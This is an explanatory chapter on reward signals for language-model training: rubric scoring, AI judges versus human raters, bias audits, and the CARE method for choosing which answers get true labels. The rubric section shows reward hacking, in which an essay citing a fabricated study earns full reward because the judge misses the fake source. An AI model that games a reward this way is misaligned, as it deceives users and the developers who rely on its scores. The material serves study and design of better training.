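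Verifiable rewards suit tasks with a known answer and programming tasks with good tests. The tests have to cover what the user needs, because a program can pass the two simplest tests and fail most of the others, as in the experiment with hurried evaluators. Someone also has to supply the correct answer or write the tests, which can be expensive for hard problems.

### Scoring an essay with a rubric

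No program can compare an essay with a single correct one. Developers can instead write a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt, and have a language model judge whether the essay meets each of them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common way to turn these judgements into a reward. Good features have positive weights and bad features have negative ones. The essay earns a criterion's weight, ignoring the sign, if it has a good feature or avoids a bad one:

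reward = weights earned ÷ sum of all weights, ignoring signs

Suppose the prompt asks for an essay on whether cities should charge drivers to enter the centre. The table gives the model's judgements of three attempts.

| Criterion | Weight | Honest essay with little evidence | Essay citing a made-up study | Blank page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a clear position | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supports its main claim with evidence | 4 | No | Yes | No |
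| Answers a serious objection | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cites a source that doesn't exist | −5 | No | No (a mistake) | No |
| Reward | | 11 ÷ 15 = 0.73 | 15 ÷ 15 = 1 | 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 |

The judge didn't notice that the study was made up, so the dishonest essay got full marks. If the judge had assessed the evidence and the fake source correctly, that essay would have scored 6 ÷ 15, or 0.4, and the honest essay would have won. A blank page would score 0.33 because it doesn't cite a fake source.

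Rubrics suit tasks such as reports and advice, where a good answer has several features that a reader can check separately. They work less well when quality depends on something the rubric doesn't list. An essay can meet every criterion and still be dull or badly organised.

Scoring can be cheap once the rubric exists. *Autorubric* (2026) describes an experiment with 402 prompts, 321 for training and 81 for checking progress. Experts had curated an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. Using a model to judge answers against these criteria cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. The researchers kept the version of the policy that scored highest on the other 81 prompts. When a different model graded new answers, the result was in the same direction but inconclusive,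 so some of the gain may be specific to how the first model scores answers.

### AI judges compared with human raters

AI feedback is far cheaper than human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI judgement costs less than one cent. At those prices, the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 from people and less than $2,000 from a model.

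How often a model agrees with people depends on the task and on how the developer asks. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) compared AI judgements with human preferences on 1,000 examples from test sets for three tasks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta:

| Task | Agreement when the model scores each answer separately | Agreement when it compares two answers |
|---|---|---|
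| Summaries | 79.3% | 72.8% |
| Helpfulness | 74.3% | 68.1% |
| Harmlessness | 81.6% | 60.3% |

Scoring worked better than comparing, whereas the 2017 study of video clips had found that people are more consistent when they compare. One possible reason is position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers testing the models presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always chose the first answer would agree with people exactly half the time.

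The agreement on summaries is high by human standards. OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time about Reddit summaries in 2020, although they were judging different pairs. But a model that matches the majority can still be a poor substitute for a particular person. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), researchers gave a model some of a person's choices between pairs of descriptions and had it predict the rest. The model was right 61.6% of the time, which the researchers considered too low to replace human evaluation. Replacing raters with one model could therefore hide the kind of disagreement that PRISM recorded.

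A judge can also inherit another model's errors. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes judges made by adding a simple classifier to a small language model and training it to match GPT-4o's verdicts. If GPT-4o regularly misses made-up studies, the small judge will probably learn to miss them too.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Suppose human raters' scores have a shared error of 0.5 and a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and an AI judge's scores have a shared error of 1 and a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. With one score from each, the expected squared error is 0.5² + 2² = 4.25 for the human and 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 for the AI. Averaging 20 scores from each reduces it to 0.45 for the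 humans and 1.01 for the AI. In this example, the AI is more accurate with fewer than five scores from each, and humans are more accurate with more than five.

This example assumes that the random errors are independent and that people share a smaller error than the AI does, which isn't always true. It also covers only the accuracy of labels, not the quality of a trained policy. According to the book, researchers haven't fully established where training on AI feedback gives better results than training on human feedback.

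### Auditing the judge

A developer can use a small number of human labels to measure an AI judge's bias. Suppose the judge labels 100,000 pairs of answers and prefers the longer answer in 72% of them. The developer picks 1,000 of these pairs at random and pays people to judge them. In this sample, the judge prefers the longer answer 70% of the time and people prefer it 55% of the time, a difference of 15 percentage points. Subtracting this difference from 72% gives an estimate that people would prefer the longer answer in 57% of the full set.

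*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops methods for combining human and AI labels while correcting for bias in the AI labels. These methods gave better training results than simply mixing the two.

An audit should look at each criterion separately, because a good average can hide a weak one. *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026) compared GPT-4o with two trained human raters on 30 comments from surgeons to trainees. Agreement between the model and the raters, corrected for chance, was 0.79 on whether the trainee could act on a comment and 0.75 on clarity, but 0.44 on more subjective qualities such as timeliness. All these figures are rough because the sample was so small.

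### Choosing which answers to pay for

Human labels can also correct a model that learns from its own answers. In mathematics, a developer without an answer key can have the policy attempt a problem several times and treat its most common answer as correct. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way improved at first and then rapidly got worse. Wrong majority answers earned rewards, so the policy gave them more often, and later majorities were wrong more often. When the researchers left out problems whose majority answer was wrong, training stayed stable.

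They then looked for the problems on which a true answer would help most. Their training method gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

The average and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at the same problem. The researchers calculate the advantages twice, once with the majority answer as the answer key and once with the true answer. The distance between the two lists (the square root of the sum of squared differences) measures how much the majority answer distorts the advantages used to train the policy.

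Suppose the policy attempts the divisor problem eight times. Five attempts forget the factor 5 and give 4 × 3 = 12, and three correctly give 24. If the majority answer, 12, is used as the key, each wrong attempt has an advantage of 0.77 and each correct one −1.29. With 24 as the key, the signs reverse, to −0.77 and 1.29. The distance between the two sets of advantages is 5.66, the largest possible for eight attempts, so training on the majority answer pushes the policy in exactly the opposite direction from training on the correct one.

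If only one of the eight attempts gives 24, and the other two give different wrong answers, the distance is 4.88. If none gives 24, the distance is 2.83. Grading against the true answer then gives every attempt the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the problem, and the label only prevents it from learning the majority's wrong answer. If the majority is right, the distance is 0 and a label would be wasted.

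Calculating this distance requires the true answer, which the developer is trying to avoid paying for. Wang and colleagues therefore built a system called CARE to predict the distance. One small network estimates how likely the majority answer is to be right, using features such as how the attempts' answers are distributed and how long they are. CARE keeps the majority answer for the problems where it seems most reliable, but gives those problems less weight if there is some doubt.

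For the remaining problems, a second network estimates how many of the minority attempts are correct, which gives an expected distance. That distance serves as an acquisition function, like those used to choose comparisons. The system requests true answers for the problems with the largest expected distances and drops the rest. Both networks then learn from the new labels.

The researchers tested CARE on three Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using true answers for 20% of the problems. The table gives average scores on six sets of competition mathematics problems.

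| Training | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| True answers for the 20% with the largest actual distances | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

For the largest model, CARE achieved almost 90% of the improvement that a full answer key gave over majority answers. Obtaining true answers for randomly chosen problems gave no clear benefit, because the policy still learned from wrong majority answers on the other problems. Obtaining them for the problems with the most scattered answers gave no consistent benefit either, perhaps because a wrong answer does more damage when most attempts agree on it.

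CARE even outperformed the method that used the actual distances. That method kept the majority answer for every problem without a true label, including many wrong ones, while CARE dropped doubtful problems. Most of the rival methods also did better when they trained only on their true labels. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from discarding bad labels. But the choice of problems to label also mattered, because CARE did worse when it obtained true labels for a random selection of the problems whose majority answers seemed unreliable.

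The experiment used an existing dataset with an answer key, so getting a label only required looking up the answer. With new problems, a mathematician would have to solve the ones that CARE selected. Those might take longer than average or be the ones experts most often get wrong, so using 80% fewer labels might reduce the cost by much less than 80%.

### Out of the loop, or further up it?

Some see these methods as removing people from training. Bai and colleagues warn that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't thoroughly tested and observed. Raters who read thousands of answers can notice problems that nobody thought to write a rule for. Before the GPT-4o update, for instance, a few testers felt that something was off even though the automatic tests looked good.

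The opposite view is that people now make decisions with wider effects. In Constitutional AI, each of the 16 principles for comparing answers guided about 11,400 labels, while a rater's click provides only one. People can also read 16 principles and object to one, whereas they can't work out the overall goal from a hundred thousand comparisons. Bai and colleagues say they aim to make human supervision "more efficient, transparent, and targeted". Their method can also spare workers the unpleasant job of provoking a chatbot into writing harmful text.

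OpenAI argues that more capable models will still need written standards, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which values should give way when they conflict. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to its Model Spec, and the company has made many changes to it in response to public feedback. Anthropic consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude on its constitution.

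The second view is right about the influence of rule-writers, but their mistakes spread just as widely. Fewer people may also make the decisions. Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a larger group should revise them. Even with written rules, people still need to read what the model produces. The researchers could reword their principles to reduce overreaction only because they had seen the problem in the trained model's answers.
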